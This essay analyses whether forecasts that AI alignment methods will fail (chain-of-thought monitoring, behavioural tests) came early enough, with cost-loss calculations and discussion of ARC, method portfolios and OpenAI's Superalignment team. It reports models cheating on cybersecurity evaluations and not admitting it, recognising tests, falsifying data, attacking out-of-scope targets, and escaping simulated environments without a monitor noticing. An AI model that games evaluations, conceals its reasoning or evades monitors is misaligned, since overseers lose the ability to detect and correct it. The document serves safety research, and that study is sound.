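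If OpenAI is right, a developer who had guarded against both predicted causes would still have seen monitorability fall. Taylor's explanation, that growing capability is the main problem, fits Astra better. It is also harder to act on, because a developer can decide not to grade the reasoning text or adopt a new architecture, but is unlikely to decide against a more capable model.

### How much warning there was

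The lead time depends on what counts as the failure. Astra's release is the earliest reasonable date, because from then on a clean reasoning text was much weaker evidence, at least for tasks that need little reasoning. This loss of evidence is the second kind of failure described at the start.

| Date | Source | What it gave a forecaster | Months before September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | The method and likely causes | 14 |
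| October 2025 | *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* | Conditions that had to stay true | 11 |
| December 2025 | *Monitoring Monitorability* | Measurements, mostly reassuring | 9 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Low controllability scores | 6 |
| May 2026 | Taylor and colleagues | Many routes to failure, no date | 4 |

None of these lead times would have been long enough for the 24-month replacement in the earlier example. The forecasts also didn't meet the standard for credibility set out at the start, because none gave a date. By that standard, C never came before the failure, so there was no lead time. But that standard is too strict for judging whether the July 2025 paper justified low-effort steps, such as measuring controllability every few months.

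A complete failure has not happened yet, and the warnings came early enough only if a replacement is ready before one does. A laboratory that began a 24-month replacement in July 2025 would finish in July 2027, and one that waited for AISI's report would finish in May 2028. OpenAI writes that if future generations show similar declines, it would probably "soon" have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour with its present monitors. Since new models arrive every few months, a replacement finished in July 2027 might be ready in time, but one finished in May 2028 would probably be too late.

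### What still works

Reading the chain of thought was never a complete check. In April 2025, before the July warning, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test answers and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

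AISI found a similar gap in July 2026, when it tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, often without writing out any reasoning about it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributed to differences in training. For part of what monitors miss, there may therefore be no capability threshold beyond which monitoring fails, because it depends on how a developer trained the model rather than on how capable the model is.

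The method still catches a good deal. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task in unrelated text, so the loss seems to be concentrated in tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, most of the difference between Astra and its predecessor disappeared when both wrote at length. In a test of deliberate sabotage, a sensitive monitor given both the reasoning and the actions missed almost nothing. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

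Reading reasoning transcripts has also helped people investigate an incident after it happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He said the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

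OpenAI released Astra despite the decline mainly because the model seemed to behave better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor, so the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If their detection rate for serious misbehaviour were only 47% as high for Astra as for Sol (34 ÷ 73), the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large is unlikely, since OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions can be detected without any reasoning text. A smaller drop could still account for part of the difference.

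### Whether a substitute was ready

One fallback is to monitor what a model does and ignore what it writes, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI found Astra's misbehaviour easier to detect from actions alone than Sol's, although it did not consider all of that gain real. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer unnamed model was 32%, so it doesn't rise with every release. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of its total runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

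Combining the two sources doesn't always help either. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra served as the monitor and missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When the monitor also received the full reasoning text, it missed 51%, Exame reports. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation. AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models on the full text. In other studies, the reasoning text helped monitors find problems they missed from actions alone, so this result probably reflects that particular pairing more than the method in general.

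OpenAI is investigating other replacements, including activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and ways to reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. It says there is real uncertainty about whether any of this will be enough. AISI was blunter, writing in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

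No substitute was ready in September 2026 or in December. The 2025 researchers forecast the direction correctly, but nobody in this record forecast the date. The one group that has compared the outcome with its expectations found that some of the decline came sooner than it had expected.

### The warnings about behavioural tests

People have long worried that models would learn to recognise tests. By September 2025 this had been measured in the deliberative alignment study described earlier, where the trained models recognised tests more often. In May 2026 AISI listed evaluation awareness among the pressures already visible. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, still provide meaningful evidence.

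Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's reasoning text mentions that the task might be a test, and the figures from late 2026 are high.

| Source of the figure | Model and setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, September | GPT-5.5, deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research, September | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
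| Apollo Research, September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, November | Six models, one particular test | 57% to 83.7% |
| OpenAI, November | Six models, real coding work | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| AISI, December | Claude Mythos 5.2, one pre-release test | 96% |

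The rows come from different tests, so only neighbouring ones are worth comparing. The 96% figure refers to models considering whether a task is a test, which is weaker than concluding that it is one. The November rows are the most useful for judging release tests. Models sometimes suspect a test during real work, but much less often than during actual tests.

In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of one simulated research task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and because the testing lasted only three days.

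Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result less informative. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this had influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on a real network. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

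### How far a recognised test can mislead

A rough worst case shows when stated awareness becomes a serious problem. Suppose that a model misbehaves at some fixed rate when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share u of real use, then

real misbehaviour ÷ misbehaviour in tests = (1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)

The midpoints of OpenAI's November ranges are about 70% in the test and 14% in real use, which makes the real rate 2.9 times the measured one. A developer can allow for that by assuming that every result is three times worse than it looks. If the test figure is 96%, the factor is more than twenty, and the result depends on the few runs in which the model suspected nothing.

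The same formula gives a failure threshold once a developer decides how much error is acceptable. If the developer can tolerate a fivefold understatement, and models suspect a test in 10% of real use, the test fails at s = 1 − 0.9 ÷ 5 = 82%. The highest rate in the November test was already slightly above that. This does not show that the models behave better whenever they suspect a test.

### A partial replacement, and what it depends on

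By Apollo's judgement, its own kind of test had stopped providing the evidence by September 2026 at the latest. That is 12 months after the deliberative alignment study and four months after AISI's report. The forecast was again right about the direction but gave no date to check. The lead time was no longer than for the chain of thought, but this time developers had at least part of a replacement.

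One example is OpenAI's simulated coding work, which resembles the simulated deployment described earlier. Astra continued real tasks while another model imitated the tools' responses. Stated awareness was far lower than in Apollo's tests. A judge model asked to pick the genuine continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

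This works well for behaviour that turns up in ordinary use. It helps much less with rare situations in which a model could do great damage, because few real tasks contain them and somebody has to invent the rest. Models have learned to recognise such artificial scenarios. Even in the simulation, the awareness rate more than tripled between Sol and Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

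The correction for voiced suspicion relies on the chain of thought, so it can miss suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Suppose two successive models both suspect a test in 80% of runs, but the first writes this down in three quarters of those runs and the second in only half. Measured awareness falls from 60% to 40%, and the newer model appears easier to test. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning may not remain legible in the text, and thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised some tests without writing so.

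The two methods could also fail together, a risk raised earlier. In one of AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. This single remark shows that one model can be aware of both its tests and its monitor, though not that the model changed its behaviour. Such awareness makes each method a less dependable fallback for the other.

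## Whether to fund forecasts or methods that do not need them

A funder could draw opposite lessons from those two cases. Both warnings were right about the direction of change and neither gave a date, so the money might go into better forecasts. Or it might go into methods that would still work if nobody saw the failure coming. The case for forecasts rests on four premises:

1. Forecasts of method failure can be accurate enough to guide a decision.
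2. They can arrive early enough for a replacement to be ready.
3. Someone with a budget will act on them.
4. Preparing only when a forecast warns of failure costs less than preparing in every case.

Cost is the best place to start, because a short calculation shows how accurate, early and persuasive a forecast has to be.

### What it costs to follow a forecast

Weather forecasters have used the cost-loss model for about a century. A road authority, for example, can pay a cost C to grit the roads, or save the money and lose L if ice forms. It should grit when the probability of ice exceeds C ÷ L, the same rule given earlier for credible forecasts. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites ratios of 0.125 for winter gritting and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, so orchard owners should protect their crop even when damage is unlikely.

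A yes-or-no forecast adds two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of real events that the forecast warned of, and the false alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which it gave a warning anyway. If the event has probability s, the average expense of following the forecast, as Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives it, is

expense = C × [sH + (1 − s)F] + L × s(1 − H)

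As an invented example, suppose that an alignment method has a 30% chance of failing, that an unprepared laboratory would lose 100 if it failed, and that preparation prevents the whole loss. The forecast has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

| Policy | Expense if preparation costs 10 | Expense if preparation costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prepare | 10 | 40 |
| Never prepare | 30 | 30 |
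| Follow the forecast | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 3 | 12 |

The forecast gives a warning 32% of the time, correctly in 18% of cases and wrongly in 14%. If preparation costs 10, acting on the warnings costs 3.2 on average. The failures it misses, 12% of all cases, cost another 12, for a total of 15.2. Always preparing would cost only 10, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the forecast. If preparation costs 40, following the same forecast is better than always preparing or never preparing.

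The forecast is useful only when preparation costs between about 18 and 56, on a scale where failure costs 100. The probability of failure is 56% after a warning and 18% without one. If preparation costs less than 18, the laboratory should prepare even without a warning, and if it costs more than 56, a warning isn't enough to justify it. Weather forecasts also help only within a range of costs. In one example, Richardson found that five-day rain forecasts gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

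The fourth premise is therefore false for preparation that takes little effort, such as building test suites or agreeing an approval process in advance. But no laboratory has the resources to prepare replacements for every method it uses, and the failure of one method is not a disaster if others still work. Both points count against the argument that laboratories should prepare for everything because the loss from an AI disaster would be far larger than the effort of any preparation.

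The replacement may also fail. If it costs 10 but has only a one in four chance of working, the laboratory should start it only when the probability of failure of the current method exceeds 10 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 40%, the same threshold as for a replacement that costs 40 and always works. Following the forecast then costs 28.7 on average, against 30 for never preparing and 32.5 for always preparing. Doubts about whether a new method will work can therefore make a forecast more useful, because they make it more wasteful to prepare for failures that never come.

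A warning that comes too late to build a replacement counts as a miss. If a third of the correct warnings are late, the effective hit rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the expense in the 40-cost case rises from 24.8 to 28.4. If the laboratory doesn't realise they are late and pays for the preparation anyway, the expense is 30.8, and it would have done better without the forecast. An ignored warning is less harmful because it adds no expense, and a laboratory that acts on half of its warnings still gets half of the saving.

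The table also shows the most a funder should pay for a forecast. In the expensive case, this forecast is worth 5.2 and a perfect one would be worth 18. Raising the hit rate by ten percentage points saves 1.8, and lowering the false alarm rate by the same amount saves 2.8. Research that cut the cost of preparation from 40 to below 18 would save more than either improvement and reduce this forecast's value to zero.

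Minimising the average loss may be the wrong aim for an organisation that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty and costs a tenth as much to prevent as to suffer. A false alarm rate of 8% minimised the average loss, while a rate of 23% minimised extreme losses. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid extreme losses should therefore want a more sensitive warning than one that minimises the average loss. However, *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. A laboratory that had built two replacements it never needed might well disregard the third warning.

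### Whether forecasts can be accurate and early enough

Nobody knows the hit rate or false alarm rate of forecasts that a whole alignment method will fail, partly because nobody has compiled the warnings that proved wrong. Weather forecasters know both rates for their forecasts because they can check one every day.

Past technology forecasts give some reason for pessimism. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people judge how far off a solution is by how hard the problem feels with their present tools, and that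 it feels about as hard two years before the solution as fifty years before. He concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of big developments with confidence more than one or two years ahead.

Yudkowsky's claim was about artificial general intelligence, and a method failure is a narrower event. Wright was guessing when somebody would solve a problem he had not solved himself. A forecaster of method failure can often measure a precursor every few months, and forecasts of AI capability a few months ahead have typically been wrong by only a doubling or two. Even if Yudkowsky's limit applies in full, it is a bigger problem for the second premise than for the first. If replacing a method takes 24 months, a forecast that becomes reliable only one or two years before the failure leaves, at best, just enough time to replace it.

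Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on a more optimistic assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It holds that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They infer that developers can test their methods and discover flawed assumptions as models improve. The methods have to work only for systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones.

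If Shah and colleagues are right that the next models will resemble the current ones, forecasts can be accurate enough and still arrive too late. Their paper explicitly places no limit on progress per calendar year, since AI systems may speed up research. A developer that plans for the next four steps in scale has four years to prepare if each step takes a year, but under five months if automated research makes each step ten times faster.

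The particular skill a method depends on can also improve abruptly even when general capability improves smoothly. For example, models' ability to solve mathematics problems without written reasoning jumped in a single generation, while broader measures of capability showed no comparable jump.

To deal with short warning, Shah and colleagues prefer methods that a developer can add quickly to its existing training process. They want the approach to be "anytime", or ready whenever it becomes necessary, which shortens the replacement time. They accept that these methods are often ad hoc and have rough edges, because they are not sure that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

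A developer that always chooses the replacement quickest to adopt may also end up with a method that fails for the same reason as the last one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods and found that the ones easiest to add to current training have almost all the same weaknesses.

### Whether anyone will act

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how people respond to warnings. In 1968 the psychologists Latané and Darley put groups of three students in a room that slowly filled with smoke, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Students who had company were looking to the others for a sign that it was acceptable to be alarmed.

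A fire alarm solves this problem, even though smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire, because people know that everyone else has heard the alarm and that nobody will think them foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for advanced AI. He thinks every sign will be open to argument, so people who wait for certainty will wait until it is too late. He also doubts that a clearer sign would help. Under what he calls the law of continued failure, an institution careless enough to ignore the problem so far will probably mishandle the next warning too.

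One reply is that fire alarms work because people install them and agree on what they mean before there is a fire. A laboratory can do the same for a method failure by writing down a measurement, a trigger level and a response before the result is known. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that nobody had convincingly described such an alarm for AI, including how much time it would leave and which projects should wait for it. Those questions are easier for a single method. A laboratory might agree, for example, to start work on activation monitoring when a controllability score reaches 10%. It would still have to keep to that agreement when doing so delays a product.

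He also suggests that people test whether uncertainty is really what holds them back by imagining that everyone agreed on the same probability and thought it proper to act on it. If they would then act, the forecast is already good enough for them, and paying for a more accurate one won't change what they do.

The law of continued failure is a weaker argument for methods that do not need forecasts than it first appears, because an organisation that ignores warnings is also unlikely to adopt a more expensive method that no immediate problem requires. An outside funder can pay for research into such a method without a laboratory's agreement, but the laboratory still has to adopt it.

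Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made a different objection on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI developers to OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre submersible with sensors to detect hull damage, and cited them when critics said the hull would fail. Its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned in January 2018 that monitoring was not enough because a hull could collapse in milliseconds. The company fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. OceanGate made several more deep dives, and on 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

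Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is useless without a theory that explains it and a plan for what to do next, and that AI researchers have neither. Their point about theory is fair, since hardly any alignment method has a known failure threshold. But the OceanGate case supports a weaker conclusion. Even without a theory of carbon fibre, the company could have adopted a rule to stop carrying passengers after any unexplained permanent change. Such a rule will often stop work for no good reason when there is no theory behind it. That would set back developers in a race, but the warning would still be of some use.

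Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human feedback, also worries about warnings that come when no existing method can fix the problem. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that better detection of misalignment could motivate more work on existing methods, but that at some point no amount of extra work may be enough. Developers could then slow down, which he thinks would probably gain months or years. He considers a four-year delay less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. If he is right, some of the money has to go into new methods before any warning arrives, or developers will have no replacement to switch to.

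### A backup plan built on explanation

Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director to work on a method that does not need forecasts of when other methods will fail. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is itself a forecast of method failure, though it has no date. ARC can plan without a date, but the probability matters because the money would be better spent on carrying out existing methods well if they were almost certain to hold.

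ARC tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, a physicist can usually use the statistics of their motion to explain why and to make an estimate that roughly matches the simulation. Nobody can do this for a large AI model, so researchers have to run it and count to find out how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem. ARC wants to estimate such rates from the network's internal workings, use the explanations to predict how the model will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. For example, a good explanation of why a model tells the truth would reveal whether it does so only when it believes it is in training.

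The method would be capability-robust in that it doesn't require people to judge the model's work or to prevent the model from recognising tests. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* mentions ARC's work as a possible source of theoretical arguments that would replace coarse tests and scale to arbitrarily powerful systems.

But the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the difficulty of each grows and gives it less than even odds. If the resources needed for explanation grow faster than those needed for training, ARC's method has a failure threshold after all. Above some model size, it would need more resources than anyone has, like human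 review of very long tasks.

Researchers could start validating the method immediately by predicting a rate from a small network's internals and then running the network to check. ARC conjectures that, for the same amount of computing, its estimates improve faster than those of the best method based on running the model. Correct predictions on increasingly large networks would be good evidence for the second bet. Researchers can't run this check on behaviour too rare to observe, where the method would be most useful, so they would have to trust the explanation there because it had worked elsewhere.

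Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He is recruiting for the project, and he presents these estimates as guesses. But he says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

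Being able to stop a project early lowers the expected cost of funding a method that will probably fail. Suppose the whole project would cost 40, with 10 spent in the first year, and 60% of failures are apparent by the end of that year. If the method has a 90% chance of failing overall, there is a 54% chance of stopping after the first year, which reduces the expected cost from 40 to about 24. A funder can therefore start funding an unlikely method without deciding how much to trust a long-range forecast, provided that the researchers say in advance what result would make them stop.

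One alternative is to wait until a method breaks and use the details of the failure to design its replacement. Christiano doubts that the details would help much. He thinks the step from a model that hacks a company to get a good score to one that tries to take over a government requires more intelligence but no new idea. He also expects the period after a breakdown to be chaotic, with people busy handling immediate threats and AI systems not yet reliable at conceptual research. As evidence that early work can last, he cites his 2016 description of powerful AI, which he thinks describes 2026 well. This is weak evidence because it is a single guess that he chose and judged himself, although the guess does concern the kind of system to prepare for and not the date.

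### Proofs of safety

A correct proof stays correct however capable the model becomes, but its assumptions may stop being true. Researchers have proved for some forms of AI debate that the honest side can win under idealised conditions, even against much stronger opponents, but a judge still has to decide the debate. Dung and Mai point out that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format, so there is plausibly some level of ability at which people could no longer judge a debate between AI systems. To validate the method, a developer would have to test whether judges are still good enough, and so would still need to know whether the systems had reached that level.

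Dung and Mai add two ways a system with a mathematical guarantee could still fail to provide safety. The guarantee may use a definition of safety that leaves out some disasters, or the proven system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

Other theorems set limits on what alignment can achieve. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers, one of which derives the minimum resources that alignment requires even in the best case. A commenter doubted how much such limits matter in practice, pointing out that a large model's training data already contains about 10¹⁵ bits of information, more than the network can store, and that some of it is much easier to learn than the rest. Theorems like these can rule out a hopeless project, but they don't show which feasible method will be ready in time.

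Proof is most useful where somebody can state a narrow property precisely and check that the assumptions hold, as with software that controls what a model may access. The proof's value doesn't depend on any forecast of the model's ability, as long as the model can't get around the software.

### A portfolio of methods

If no single method is certain to keep working, a developer can use several and hope that they don't all fail together. Dung and Mai checked their seven methods for seven general weaknesses: high cost to the developer, very high or suddenly rising capability, early deception, collusion between AI systems, misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and dangerous generalisation from training.

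| Method | Fails if capability is very high or jumps | Likely to cost developers too much | Weaknesses out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Yes | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | Yes | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes | No | 6 |
| AI debate | Yes | Unclear | 5 or 6 |
| Representation engineering | No | No | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | No | Yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Unclear | Yes | 1 to 3 |

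Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. Representation engineering finds the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals.

None of the seven methods in the table is robust in every respect. Only representation engineering is both affordable and unaffected by rising capability, but it has a serious weakness, because a model that became deceptive before researchers applied the technique might learn to trick it. Iterated amplification holds up as capability rises because people break up the tasks and so control what the system learns, but this human involvement also makes it expensive.

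These are two researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and the researchers call them exploratory. Their text and table disagree in places. For example, the text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and counting those would raise its total from two to four.

A less reliable method can be the better addition to a portfolio if it fails independently of the methods already there. Suppose a laboratory's present method has a 20% chance of failing. One candidate fails 10% of the time, but always together with the present method, so there is a 10% chance that both fail. Another fails 30% of the time, independently of the present method, which reduces that chance to 6%. Dung and Mai recommend favouring research on methods with unusual weaknesses for this reason, and suggest combining debate with representation engineering because each covers most of the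 other's gaps. The combination is still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven methods.

Christiano also expects methods to fail together. He says most current research tries either to make training generalise well or to stop a misaligned model from doing harm. The first kind could fail all at once if very capable models come to pursue whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of training. The second could fail when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. He says nobody knows when that will happen, but it would affect many forms of monitoring at about the same time.

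Methods with different failure thresholds have another advantage if they fail separately. When the method with the lowest threshold fails, everyone can see that failures of this kind happen, and the other methods still work while researchers develop a replacement. The thresholds must be far apart, however. For the second failure to come 24 months after the first, the second threshold must be about 12 times as high as the first if the capability doubles every 207 days, 48 times if it doubles every 131 days, and nearly 300 times if it doubles every 89 days. Choosing such a portfolio requires estimating where each method fails, which is forecasting, though a funder who knew the thresholds would not need to forecast the dates.

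Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as a way of training models that don't resist being shut down, in case such resistance becomes a serious problem. Developing the method costs money now, but the developer pays for adopting it only if the problem appears. After a forecast, the developer then only has to adopt the method, which takes much less time than developing and adopting a new one.

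### Which futures the money is for

A method that needs ten years of research is useless if present methods fail in two, and one designed for today's models may be of little use in ten years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares how much good the same effort would do in each future, which Forethought calls leverage, and leaves aside how likely each future is.

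Its answer for reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on what someone can contribute. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if automation comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. Funders probably have more leverage if it comes nearer 2035. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well within two years, but over ten years they can build organisations and train researchers, and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

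Forethought's two contributors also estimate that, if people kept control, the future would be 29% and 54% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027. By these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought calls the note rough, and the contributors say that a slightly different model, or estimating on another day, could have reversed the order.

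On this view, researchers who already know the field should work on repairs, detailed plans using available techniques, and forecasts for the next year or two. Funders can back slower work on capability-robust methods. But they also need the probabilities that Forethought leaves out. A funder who gives 2027 a 60% chance and 2035 a 15% chance should favour 2035 only if the money would do more than four times as much good in that scenario. Forethought published the note in January 2026, before the November evidence led some forecasters to expect automation much sooner. A funder persuaded by that evidence has less reason to hold money back for slow projects, even if Forethought is right about leverage.

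### What a late forecast is still good for

Laboratories have quicker responses to a warning than building a replacement, but the cost-loss model leaves them out and therefore counts a late warning as a miss. Suppose a late warning lets the laboratory restrict the AI model's use, which costs 15 and reduces the loss from 100 to 50. In the earlier example where a third of the correct warnings are late and preparation costs 40, the average expense then falls from 28.4 to 26.3. This offsets more than half of the expense that lateness had added.

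Forecasts also help a laboratory choose its next method, even when they come too late to save the present one and the dates are very uncertain. If one candidate is expected to fail at twice the current level of capability and another at twenty times, the second will last 3.3 doublings longer. That is about 10 months at the fastest of METR's growth rates and 23 at the slowest. The laboratory can pick the second without knowing which rate is right, although it needs to know roughly the capability level at which each method fails.

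Stopping reliance on a method requires the least warning, because no replacement has to be ready. A laboratory that expects its release tests to become uninformative can decide now that good results will count for less in its next safety case, and say which other evidence it will require. The first prominent warning about chain-of-thought reading came too late to develop a replacement that takes 24 months, but it left plenty of time to write such a rule before GPT-6 Astra's release. The rule would have required OpenAI either to hold the model back or to justify its release with other evidence. Similarly, OceanGate could have stopped diving on the day of the bang, even though the eleven months before the implosion might not have been enough to design and test a new hull.

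## How laboratories and funders have used these forecasts

After a warning, laboratories often add a test, hire a team or delay a release. These changes look like responses to the warning, but the laboratories may have had other reasons for them. A laboratory has clearly used a forecast if it changed a plan after the forecast and the people who wrote the new plan gave the forecast as a reason. Requiring a stated reason will miss some real cases, because companies publish little about how they assign staff and computing power. Without that requirement, though, almost every safety measure since July 2025 could pass for a response to the warning about chain-of-thought reading.

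A forecast can change when a company tests its models without changing its research plan, which sets the methods people develop. For example, a company that retests its models whenever training compute doubles is relying on a forecast of sorts, since it assumes that nothing dangerous will appear within one doubling, but this doesn't lead anyone to start work on a replacement method.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

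The clearest case of a forecast setting a research plan came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that OpenAI's current techniques, which relied on training with human judgements, "will not scale to superintelligence" because people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

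This is closer to a usable forecast than most of the later warnings because it includes a method, a capability level and a rough date. But the capability level is vague, and nobody had measured how far away it was.

OpenAI planned to solve the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027. That would leave 30 months to spare if superintelligence came at the end of 2029, but none if it came in mid-2027. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a very large scale to do the remaining research.

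OpenAI's plan required a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. As a final check, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI would consider the problem solved only if the evidence also convinced other researchers, so the four-year schedule had to include time for validation. A footnote added that methods could also fail if models became able to detect and undermine their supervision during training.

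OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders had resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra processors. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's support, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

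It would have been hard to hold OpenAI to the promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the last year, which would have begun in July 2026. The 20% also referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

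The forecast did not cause the plan to fail. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by promising "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn describes this as putting much more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on finding theoretical ways to make future ones safe. OpenAI had replaced a research plan that had a deadline with something closer to a testing schedule. The posts Kahn quotes contain no reason to think superintelligence had become less likely.

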